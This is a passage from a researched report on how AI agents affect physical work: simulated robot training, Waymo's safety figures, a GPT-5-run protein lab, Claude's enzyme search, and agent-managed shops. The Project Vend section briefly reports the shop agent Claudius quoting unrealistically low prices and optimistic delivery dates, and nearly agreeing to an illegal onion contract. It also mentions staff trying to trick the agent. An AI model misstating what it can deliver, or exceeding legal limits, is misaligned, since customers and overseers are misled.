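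Swift takes about 40 milliseconds to turn what it senses into a command, while an expert pilot takes about 220. Its quicker reactions let it take off 120 milliseconds earlier on average, about a quarter of its half-second lead in the fastest race. It gained much of the rest by flying tighter turns, which it learned to do in the simulator.

### Driving, where verdicts are rare

Self-driving cars depend on far more real practice. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, completed its first million miles without a driver by early 2023, with two collisions of the kind that human drivers would usually report to the police (Waymo, 2023). By the end of June 2026 the total was over 270 million miles, according to Waymo's September analysis. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and had reported more than 500,000 a week by 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi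 access to teens in six US cities*.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same five cities. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles for Waymo, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less common for Waymo. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 collisions with other vehicles that caused injuries, while human drivers would have had about 404.

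The figures come from Waymo, although the research behind them has passed peer review, and they cover the conditions Waymo has chosen. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo paused its service in San Antonio, which is not one of the five cities in the comparison, after a car drove into floodwater. The company then updated the software to detect water better and checked which areas tend to flood, according to KSAT's *Are driverless cars ‘Waymo’ or way less expensive?* (2026).

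Cars on the road can practise only in real time, so a fleet accumulates experience slowly compared with simulation. El Español reports that Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is about 27,000 hours of driving a day. The workstation that trained ANYmal would gather about twice as many hours of simulated walking in a day. But cars on the road encounter events, such as a flooded street, that simulator designers may not have thought to include.

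The crashes that matter most in judging a self-driving car are also the rarest. An earlier analysis by Waymo estimated that its fleet, then driving over 4 million miles a week, had 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and was preventing about one every eight days. Those figures imply one such crash for roughly every 4 million miles of human driving and every 50 million miles of Waymo's, or about one every three months for the whole fleet. If a software update doubled that rate, detecting the change from crash records would take about a year. Developers who cannot wait that long have to use substitutes, such as counting near misses or replaying recorded situations in a simulator with the details changed. The crash statistics also cannot show how much of the cars' skill came from simulators and how much from the road.

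### Contact, cloth and fingers

Simulators work best when robots touch few things. Even for a walking robot, calculating contacts takes a large share of the computing time. Rudin and colleagues reduced these calculations by letting only the feet, shins, knees and body collide with anything, and the simulation ran about twice as fast late in training, when the robots had spread out and fell less often. Hands are harder to simulate because they touch an object at many points at once, and each finger can slip. Cloth is harder still because it bends into countless shapes and rests against itself. OpenAI's simulated training took up to 14 days for turning a block in a robot hand and several months for solving a Rubik's cube.

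Household simulators also have to generate images of the room for the robot, whereas ANYmal's controller needed only a list of numbers. This is partly why one graphics processor could simulate thousands of walking robots, while Larchenko and colleagues ran only six household simulations on one.

Small errors also matter more when a robot handles objects than when it moves around. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. A simulator that is slightly wrong about friction can therefore still teach a robot to walk, but the same error could make a gripper drop the glass. A backflip mostly requires a robot to control its own body in the air, which helps explain why robots could do backflips before they could reliably open doors. Executives discuss this contrast in *Robots are really advancing because they’re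 learning to think for themselves* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The roboticists interviewed by Quanta Magazine think force is the missing part. Most controllers learn where to put the robot's limbs, but learn only indirectly how hard to push. A robot can compensate by moving slowly, as Boston Dynamics' Atlas does when it handles car parts. Pulkit Agrawal, also at MIT, is trying to have humanoids practise yielding to forces in the simulator, instead of simply moving from one fixed position to the next.

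Another approach is to learn the simulator from recordings. A *world model* is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what will happen next, so nobody has to write equations for how a towel folds. The models of Swift's errors and ANYmal's motors were small steps in this direction, since both learned from measurements what the equations left out. The robot company 1X derives its robots' movements from a model that first learned to generate video. Skild AI instead trains one controller in conventional simulators on many robot bodies, and has shown it adapting to jammed motors and missing limbs.

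World models have their own weakness, because video shows a bottle cap turning but does not record how hard the hand twisted it. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, says that both video and human demonstrations lack much of the information a robot needs to control force. Simulators are already useful for testing handling skills, even where they work poorly for training. When the Toyota Research Institute compared two ways of training robots, it ran 47,000 attempts in simulation and 1,800 on real robots.

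### What walking can tell us

Moravec's explanation should apply to walking as much as to grasping, since walking is at least as old in evolution. Yet machines learned to walk much sooner, with the help of fast simulated practice. This suggests that slow trials, more than evolutionary age, explain why robot hands are clumsy. Flying and driving are weak tests of Moravec's explanation, because people evolved to do neither. They do show that machines can master a physical task with enough practice, whether in a simulator or on the road.

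The evidence for trial speed has a serious weakness, however. Walking involves few contacts and tolerates small errors, which makes it easier to learn as well as easy to simulate. If a real robot can learn to walk in 20 minutes, walking may not need fast trials. The simulated robots had 819 hours of practice, about 2,500 times as much. The difference is partly due to the training methods, because simulated practice was so fast that there was little reason to limit it. The resulting controller also had to handle stairs and obstacles.

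Rudin and colleagues' faster training method let researchers make more attempts in the same time, but it did not produce a better walking controller. They wanted to show that training could be quick, and they considered a controller that had trained for 120 hours to be more robust than theirs.

A cleaner test would vary only the speed of practice on a single skill. OpenAI's cube-solving hand is the closest example for handling objects, because it learned in a simulator, but it took months whereas walking took minutes. If contact simulation becomes a hundred times faster and hands still improve slowly, something other than simulation speed must be limiting them, perhaps touch sensors or the variety of objects.

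Practising a physical skill in a simulator is digital work. A fast agent could design the training, run it and correct the mistakes without waiting for a robot, but the finished controller could still move only as fast as legs, propellers or traffic allow. When KSAT's reporters took a Waymo to the airport in San Antonio, the trip took 31 minutes instead of the usual 15 because the company's cars did not use freeways there. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave a record 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026, but that nearly half of its miles there carried no passenger. Faster thinking would do little to fix either problem, but the company keeps adding cities because passengers pay for the ride no matter how long the car's computer has to wait.

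## Laboratories and hired people: how agents reach the physical world

An agent without a robot can still act on the physical world by sending instructions to automated equipment or to people. The instructions arrive almost at once, but the equipment or people then have to carry them out.

### Six rounds in six months

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried this arrangement on *cell-free protein synthesis*, a way of making protein outside living cells. Technicians break bacteria open and mix the extract with salts, sugars, other ingredients and DNA that specifies the protein. The cost of a gram of protein depends heavily on the recipe. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 looked for cheaper recipes.

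In each round, GPT-5 designed experiments for a batch of plastic plates, each with 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 recipes, four times each. A checking program rejected designs that the equipment could not carry out. Robots in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory then dispensed the ingredients, kept the plates warm for about 20 hours and measured how brightly each well glowed. The test protein is fluorescent, so a brighter well held more of it. GPT-5 received the measurements, wrote notes on what seemed to work, and designed the next batch.

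Six rounds took six months and used 480 plates. The best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 calculated for the best recipe published at the time. It also yielded 27% more protein.

The chemistry took up little of the six months, since six consecutive 20-hour incubations take only five days. The last three rounds took two months in total, or about 20 days each. If GPT-5 had spent a full day designing each of them, designing them instantly would have shortened each round by only 5%. Much of the remaining time probably went to running and supplying the laboratory.

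People did much of that work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the programs that controlled the robots and loaded the ingredients and plates. In the first round, copies of the same recipe gave very different results, so the staff reformulated some solutions until the robots could dispense them accurately. After the third round, they changed the DNA design and found a better way to prepare the bacterial extract. GPT-5 also proposed more than 20 additional ingredients, which people had to buy. Most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale, and a faster model could not have tested them either.

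Speed did more to increase the number of recipes in each round than to shorten the rounds. A person spending one minute on each of the 7,809 recipes tested in the last round would have needed more than three working weeks to write them. However, an ordinary program can also generate recipes to fill plates, and researchers had already applied machine learning to this problem.

Choosing designs more carefully did not clearly help. For the first three rounds, a second model criticised and scored the designs, and the researchers chose partly by those scores. For the next two, they chose at random from the designs that passed the checks, and the cost still fell. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs.

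It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Performance jumped in the fourth round, just after people had improved the DNA and the extract and given the model a computer, internet access, fuller data and the rival team's paper. But GPT-5 had proposed several of the rival recipe's important ingredients before it saw the paper.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes slow iteration as the bottleneck in much of biology and autonomous laboratories as a means of removing it. The laboratory in this study produced almost 150,000 measurements in six months, or about 800 a day. Smith and colleagues consider that enough for reinforcement learning, but it is about 40,000 times fewer than the 33 million daily attempts estimated earlier for 100,000 coding sandboxes. OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers one protein. The researchers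 tried one of the better recipes on 12 others, and it made clearly visible amounts of six.

Laboratories that choose their own next experiment existed before GPT-5. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026), a survey, lists a robot that moves freely around a chemistry laboratory, and systems that make materials in tiny channels of liquid while a statistical method picks the next mixture. Such statistical methods already chose quickly, so a language model adds background knowledge and new ideas more than speed. The tiny channels fit Sandberg's argument that small systems suit fast controllers, because a small volume of liquid heats and mixes quickly.

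### Reasoning about other people's experiments

An agent doesn't have to wait for a laboratory when somebody has already done the experiment. In one case from *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), researchers gave GPT-5 Pro data they had collected on immune cells. They concluded that its explanation would have saved them a long search for the mechanism, and that the model had noticed things they had missed. They were judging with hindsight, though, and still had to run several experiments it recommended before they could publish.

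Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports the result of a much larger search, the first result from a biology laboratory the company set up that spring. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for a closer look, which would take an expert weeks or months.

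In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a row of short, repeated pieces of DNA next to two genes, one for an enzyme and one for a protein of unknown function. The layout resembles CRISPR, and Anthropic named the system ART. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. The claim of novelty is therefore based on the repeats and the second protein.

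If all 950 agents worked throughout, they used about 20,000 hours of computing, far more than the few hundred hours an expert would work over weeks or months. The search finished in a day mainly because the agents could examine different genes at the same time.

It also relied on slow work before and after. People had to collect the samples and sequence the DNA before there was a database to search. Anthropic's scientists then did all the laboratory experiments themselves. Nobody yet knows what ART does. No outside scientists had reviewed the paper when Anthropic announced the finding. Amodei told the UN Security Council that ART might become a new way to edit genes, but he called the finding preliminary.

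The search may have relied on another set of slow experiments. Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He said the team had studied the system for four years and had used Anthropic's models regularly for the last three, according to *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek*, an account of the same report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet. The team had not published its findings, and Mestre asks whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or partly drew on his team's work.

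Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to such records. An outsider would need Anthropic's training data and logs to confirm this. Amodei also mentioned that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system, which makes it more believable that anyone could have found the pattern in the data.

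Even if Claude found ART without help from Copenhagen, comparing its 21 hours with the four years Mestre's team spent would exaggerate its advantage, because the team was studying the system while the agents only had to notice it. Anthropic's scientists will have to run their own experiments to find out what ART does.

### Advice in unskilled hands

An agent without laboratory robots depends on people, whose skill limits how much its advice can achieve. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested this with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. Some could consult language models, while the rest had only the internet. On the main measure, 5.2% of those with a model succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without, or about four people against five if the groups were similar in size. The trial therefore found no overall benefit from the models, but with so few successes it could easily have missed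 a modest one. The models dated from mid-2025, and later ones may do better.

Models of the same age did help with a different physical task. In August 2025, Anthropic divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both teams finished. That team's biggest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. The other team gave up on the easiest method because it believed a false claim it had found online, until the organisers gave it a hint.

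*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a second trial, in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked without a team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot and approved the model's commands.

| Who did the programming | Four tasks that all finished | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 min | Not finished |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 min | 264 min |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three runs | 9 min 35 s | 12 min 7 s |

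The five tasks mostly involved reading data from the robot and writing programs, so they resemble software work. Opus 4.7 did not complete the remaining step, bringing the ball back. It placed the robot behind the ball but controlled the push poorly. People steering by hand had learned to nudge the ball back after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked. As with the robot hands, the difficulty was correcting small errors of movement as they happened.

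The first trial compared only two teams of four on a single day, so its result may partly reflect who was on which team. Even so, the contrast with Hong's novices makes sense. Claude's advice about the robot dog was mostly code, which a computer executes exactly as written. A laboratory novice has to turn written advice into movements and may not notice mistakes.

### Shops with an agent in charge

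Running a shop involves more kinds of physical work than running a laboratory, and an agent can hire people to do all of it. In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, and Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire Claudius" if it were entering the vending business.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which weekly losses became rare. One of the most useful changes made the agent, Claudius, slower. It had been answering requests immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Anthropic made it check suppliers first, so it quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were realistic. Customers had to wait for delivery either way, and the faster answers had only made the quotes less accurate.

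People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and approved every purchase. They also saved the agents from bad decisions, such as agreeing to a type of onion contract that American law has banned since 1958. Customers paid real money, but most were Anthropic staff, and some were trying to trick the shopkeeping agent.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a physical shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and put an agent called Luna in charge. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna chose the stock, advertised jobs and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It also found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone,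 paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*.

The painters show that an agent can hire people through services built for human customers. RentAHuman, a service meant for agents that need people, appeared in 2026. The number of jobs that agents ordered and paid for there, excluding any their owners arranged for publicity, would be better evidence of demand than a long list of people offering their labour, which would show only that workers are interested.

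Luna hired people quickly but was slow to manage them. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it only issued warnings and arranged training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna could have reread the policy within seconds at any time, so the delay came from its poor memory, not from waiting on the outside world.

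After five months, just over $60,000 of the budget remained, according to *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), from the German trade publication etailment. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI had cost about the same. Luna had calculated early on that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, but it was earning around $130.

The real loss was probably larger. If the revenue went back into the budget, Luna spent about $60,000. Five months' rent and the cost of the AI would come to $57,500, leaving $2,500 for wages, stock and decoration, so Andon Labs must have paid some of those costs separately.

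Luna works around the clock on the company's instructions. Hanson argues against paying for a mind to think while it waits, and his argument would apply to whatever part of the $20,000 went to hours when little was happening in the shop.

The rent, wages and sales are real, but the shop is a poor guide to whether agent-run shops can be profitable. Andon Labs employs all the staff and guarantees their pay, and its founders say they want to study what agents can do, not build a chain. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the company. It could serve both purposes without making a profit.

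Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where a different agent, Mona, is the manager. *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a report by the Vietnamese news site Kenh14, describes a visit in November 2026, when the café was still making no profit. Mona had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food in the summer because unsold items were going to waste, and a barista said that customers now walked out at lunchtime. If the report is accurate, Mona may have made this mistake because staff can count the pastries they throw away, but customers who leave without buying anything don't appear in the sales records.

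### Who does the waiting

Delegation in these cases supports the prediction about how fast agents spend their time. The agents designed plates, searched sequences, wrote code and sent messages, while robots and people did the slow physical work, as comparative advantage would lead us to expect.

Because agents can act through laboratories and hired people, the prediction that fast agents will concentrate on digital work is a weaker guide to which industries they will affect. It could hold for almost every hour that every agent works and still be misleading about where agents matter. A survey that classified agents by employer would put GPT-5 in a biology laboratory and Luna in a shop, although both did only digital work.

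Agents that delegate physical work still have to wait for it to be done. An agent that needs one day to plan a 20-day round could plan for 20 laboratories, but somebody would have to build and supply the other 19. Luna can write a work schedule for a hundred shops, but each shop still needs somebody to open it.

None of these agents chose physical work over digital work. People connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots, and Andon Labs told Luna to open a shop and make a profit. If Andon Labs had told Luna only to make a profit, Luna's choice of business would have been some evidence about which kind of work an agent prefers.

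## Progress, use and spending compared across domains

Each case so far had its own tests, so a robot's score for folding towels is little help in judging whether it is ahead of or behind an agent that fixes bugs. A few researchers have put several kinds of work on one scale.

### Time horizons beyond software

METR built its time horizon measure for software, and in July 2025 *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended it to other kinds of work. METR used published scores on nine existing benchmarks and ran no new experiments. It estimated how long the benchmarks' tasks take people, then calculated which horizon would best explain the scores.

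The calculation assumes that the odds of success fall by a fixed factor each time a task doubles in length. In METR's software data the factor is about 1.8, so an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. METR can estimate the factor directly for benchmarks that have separate results for easy and hard tasks. When only an overall score is available, METR uses the software factor and finds the horizon that would produce that score, but warns that this can cause large errors.

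Software, maths contests and science questions had similar time horizons, of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, although that work is just as digital. They were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks, an error similar to a robot missing a glass, appeared in more than 75% of 550 sampled failures on OSWorld, a test of desktop chores. But agents also lagged on a web test, even when they could read a page's underlying code, so poor aim may not explain the whole gap.

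Progress was slowest in driving. The horizon of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which requires a driver ready to take over, doubled about every 20 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow 8-fold in five years, compared with about 33,000-fold if it doubled every four months.

These two rates measure different things. For driving, METR used drivers' reports of how far their cars went before the driver took over, and converted miles into minutes by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If drivers take over every 100 minutes on average, and are equally likely to do so at any moment, half of all 69-minute drives pass without a takeover, so the horizon is 69 minutes. A longer drive only gives the software more chances to fail, while a longer programming task may also need a more complicated plan.

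Drivers can also take over out of caution, or use the software only on roads where they trust it. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but could not include it, because Waymo does not publish the necessary data. The 20-month figure therefore comes from one company's cars and is a poor estimate of how much more slowly physical skills improve than digital ones.

METR's post covers robot hands only in its appendix. For RLBench's 18 simulated handling tasks, METR based the human time on the length of the demonstrations supplied with them. A robot arm performed those demonstrations, so a person might finish the tasks much sooner. METR lists task-by-task RLBench scores among the data it would still like to have.

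The BEHAVIOR household tests allow a rough estimate of how fast the time horizon for chores is growing. The 50 older chores average 6.6 minutes, and the best comparable success rates were 14.4% in 2025 and 38.1% a year later. If every chore took exactly 6.6 minutes and METR's software factor applied, the horizon would have risen from about 50 seconds to just under four minutes, doubling every five or six months. That rate is within the range METR found for software and reasoning.

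The estimate is based on two scores and a borrowed factor for how much the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. If the odds instead fell by a factor of 2.7 for each doubling in length, the horizon would have doubled only every nine months. All the chores were also simulated, so the result doesn't show how quickly robots are improving in real kitchens. It does suggest that object handling can improve quickly where researchers can reset and score each attempt automatically. The horizon for chores is still very short compared with METR's horizon for the best software agent it has measured, which is at least 16 hours, or about 250 times as long.

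METR points out that benchmark tasks nearly always take little effort to run and score, which makes it easy to train systems on them. All its benchmarks can therefore be scored quickly, which might explain the rapid progress on them. Tesla's record is the only entry that comes from ordinary use, and driving is the only physical skill whose progress METR discusses, so the comparison cannot show whether progress in driving was slow because driving is physical or because it was measured in ordinary use.

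### What people use agents for

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface in late 2025 and early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, while business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few per cent at most. The Decoder's headline for its report on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, is exaggerated, because about half of the calls were outside software engineering.

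Counting calls exaggerates software's share of jobs, because a coding agent searches, edits and tests many times, while an agent that answers a customer may look up one order. If software jobs averaged 11 calls each and all other jobs averaged three, software could make up half the calls but only about 21% of the jobs. However, Anthropic analysed Claude Code separately, so software's share across all its products may be higher than its share on the public interface.

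The sample covers one company's customers, and developers who want help with code may be more likely to choose Anthropic. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not check the classifications by hand because of its privacy rules. Anthropic also left out any activity that only a few customers shared, which could hide unusual physical uses. One reported group of calls involved moving containers of metallic sodium in a laboratory, but Anthropic cannot tell whether such actions really happened or were simulated.

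Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, so a low figure would be expected if most agents work on code and documents. The figure does not show how many agents control machines, because a robot can often put back what it picked up.

Merlin Stein of the UK's AI Security Institute, in *How are AI agents used?* (2026), compares earlier studies of AI products with 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. The table gives the share of activity belonging to computer and mathematical occupations, which employ about 1.8% of the world's workers.

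| Record | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing Copilot, 2024 | Conversations | 6.5% |
| Perplexity's Comet browser agent, 2025 | Requests | 30.4% |
| Claude's chat service, November 2025 | Conversations | 36.0% |
| ChatGPT, 2024–25 | Usage | 36.6% |
| Anthropic's interface for developers, November 2025 | Usage | 51.7% |
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, 2025 | Tokens | 58.0% |
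| Published agent tools, 2024–26 | Downloads | 92.0% |

Software's share is highest in the services that programmers use most. Comet is a browser agent, a natural choice for booking flights or reading web pages, and fewer than a third of its requests concerned computing or mathematics. The 92% for published tools is probably too high for agents in general. Stein notes that downloads mostly show what developers are trying out and do not show whether an agent ever used the tool. Downloads are also concentrated in a few tools, and 13 packages received 79% of the downloads from one of the two registries.

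Agent use looks more evenly spread across fields in a survey of organisations than in counts of calls. In a survey that Stein cites, 69 practitioners named the fields in which they used agents. Technology was named by 48%, finance and banking by 44%, and corporate services by 42%. The sample is small, respondents could name several fields, and the survey gives a bank with one agent as much weight as a software company with a thousand.

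Stein matched only 1,475 published tools, or 0.8% of the collection, to physical jobs in production, transport, repair, construction and cleaning. This is an imperfect measure of how many tools operate equipment, because a program that only tracks parcels could count as transport and one that controls a laboratory instrument could count as science. Companies may also keep the software for their own machines private.

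These records fit the prediction that agents will concentrate in digital work, but they do not show that speed is the reason. None of them compares fast agents with slow ones, and software usually came first because programmers build the agents. Anthropic suggests that people also learn to trust coding agents sooner because they can run the code and see whether it works. Checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. If that is right, quick checks attract agents' owners to a domain as well as helping developers train the models.

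At present, people often wait for AI agents, and speed mattered to those using Claude Code. In a sample of 500,000 times that users interrupted it, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

### Agents with no task

Usage records show what people ask for, so evidence of what agents choose has to come from agents that have not been given a task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six models from four companies that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and its notes from one cycle became the starting point for the next. The models could only store and search notes and message a human operator.

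In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. In four, it ran experiments on its own behaviour, such as predicting its next action, and in the other seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. All six runs with OpenAI's models became projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 became philosophy. Because the preference varies so much with the model, it probably comes from training. Szeider also attributes these patterns mainly to training data and the models' design.

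One of the OpenAI agents invented a search method based on the scent trails of ants, with an added scent that warned other ants away. It wrote a program to test the idea but couldn't run it, so it traced the program's steps in writing and found four mistakes. This was digital work without quick feedback. It is not evidence that the agent preferred digital work, because the agent had no way to watch real ants, order a part or hire anyone.

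*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that receives a person's prompts and feedback but writes its own next task. This gives it more freedom over its goals, but it can still do only what its tools allow.

Bostrom's claim is also hard to test on current systems. The mind he imagined keeps thinking while the teacup falls, but a language model does no computing while it waits for a tool. The result it then reads looks the same whether the tool took a second or a day. Szeider's agents, for example, could ask the operator a question, and the answer appeared as the next entry. Unless the harness reports the elapsed time or lets the agent do something else while it waits, the agent has no reason to avoid a long wait.

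A fair test of which tasks a model chooses would therefore need a clock, a deadline and equally rewarding tasks of four kinds: quick digital, slow digital, quick physical and slow physical. If the model chose more quick tasks, both digital and physical, when it ran faster, waiting time would be affecting its choices. If it chose digital tasks regardless of its own speed or how long the tasks took, something other than waiting would explain the preference.

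### Money for robots

According to the scarcity objection, cheap digital work should make physical work relatively valuable and draw effort towards it. Investment in robots did rise sharply in 2026, although the totals vary by data provider. *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from the venture capital firm F-Prime. HeadTopics' *ロボット・フィジカルAI企業の資金調達、2026年上半期に334億ドルで2025年通年を上回る* summarises a Business Insider article that used PitchBook data, and Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics* uses Crunchbase data.

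| Count | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| F-Prime, robotics | $22.1 billion | $50.7 billion by the end of September, $60.7 billion projected for the year |
| PitchBook, robotics and AI for machines | $28.7 billion | $33.4 billion in the first half |
| Crunchbase, venture capital for robotics start-ups | $4.3 billion in the third quarter | $9.9 billion in the third quarter |

Part of the investment in physical work has little to do with replacing manual workers. PitchBook's total for the first half of 2026 includes $5 billion for the defence company Anduril and $1.75 billion for Saronic, which builds self-steering ships, together a fifth of the total. Two other large deals went to Skild AI and Physical Intelligence, which mainly develop software to control robots, so some of the money pays for digital work.

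Spending on software agents is harder to isolate, because much of it goes to companies whose general models do many things. A crude comparison is with all private investment in AI, which Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, puts at $344.7 billion in 2025, up 127.5% from 2024. F-Prime's count of robotics investment rose only 11% that year, from $19.9 billion, so it fell from about 13% of Lynch's total to about 6%. The two counts may include different deals, but a drop that large suggests that robotics' share of investment was shrinking while coding agents were improving quickly.

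Investment in robotics began to grow much faster in 2026. If all private investment in AI grew by 127.5% again, the $60.7 billion that F-Prime projects for robotics would be about 8% of it, still below the 2024 share. The surge could therefore reflect either a general boom in AI or a shift towards physical work.

Investors could have several reasons for the surge. *Physical AI's $47.4B Surge* (2026), from the newsletter AsiaAI.FYI, gives one close to the scarcity objection: AI has made software easy to copy, so investors want companies whose machines are harder to imitate. This is the newsletter's interpretation, and it offers no evidence from investors. In the article that HeadTopics summarises, Ken Goldberg says that software companies mostly compete for work on screens, while robot companies are aiming at all physical labour. That market was enormous long before software became cheap.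 Robots have also improved, which would attract money even if the price of digital work had not changed.

Prices would be a better test than investment totals, which only show what people expect to earn. If scarcity is the cause, the price of plumbing or laboratory work should rise relative to that of software, and it should rise most where cheap software increases demand for the physical work. Investment totals do not yet show that fast agents are doing physical work, since the money must first be spent on developing robots that can do it.

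### Forecasts for screens and hands

Well-known expert forecasts of AI do not give separate dates for cognitive and physical work. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April and May 2026 about *artificial general intelligence*, which it defined only by non-physical work. The system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

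The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that a system meeting the survey's definition exists. If that happens, their median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, said 2047. The definition leaves out physical work, so the survey gives no date for robots to match people.

AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about when AI will reach two milestones. The first is when machines can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than people. The second is when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecasts gave even odds of reaching the first by 2047 and the second by 2116.

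The 69-year gap mostly shows that researchers answer differently when asked about jobs instead of tasks, rather than how long robots will need to catch up with software. Neither milestone is limited to cognitive work, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also says the "every task" definition seems to include robotics. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

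These forecasts also change a great deal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 2022 and 2023 the forecast date for every task moved 13 years earlier and the date for every occupation 48 years earlier. Surveys also disagree with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect machines to master non-physical work in 2050, three years later than AI Impacts' researchers expect them to master everything. The surveys differ in respondents, years and definitions, so the gap between the two dates is not meaningful.

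Forecasters may also have underestimated progress in software. The institute's median expert predicted that, by the end of 2026, the longest task an AI could complete 80% of the time on METR's test would take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

Automating physical occupations takes extra time that capability forecasts leave out, because companies have to manufacture the robots. On Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a page of forecasts for that occupation's employment up to 2035, one forecaster calls humanoid robots experimental, while another expects them to affect jobs soon. A third points out that eliminating seven million jobs would take a lot of robots. At the typical speeds described earlier, a robot does two to seven hours of a person's work in a day. Replacing seven million eight-hour shifts would therefore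 take 8 million to 28 million robots, and AgiBot, one of the larger makers, has built about 10,000.
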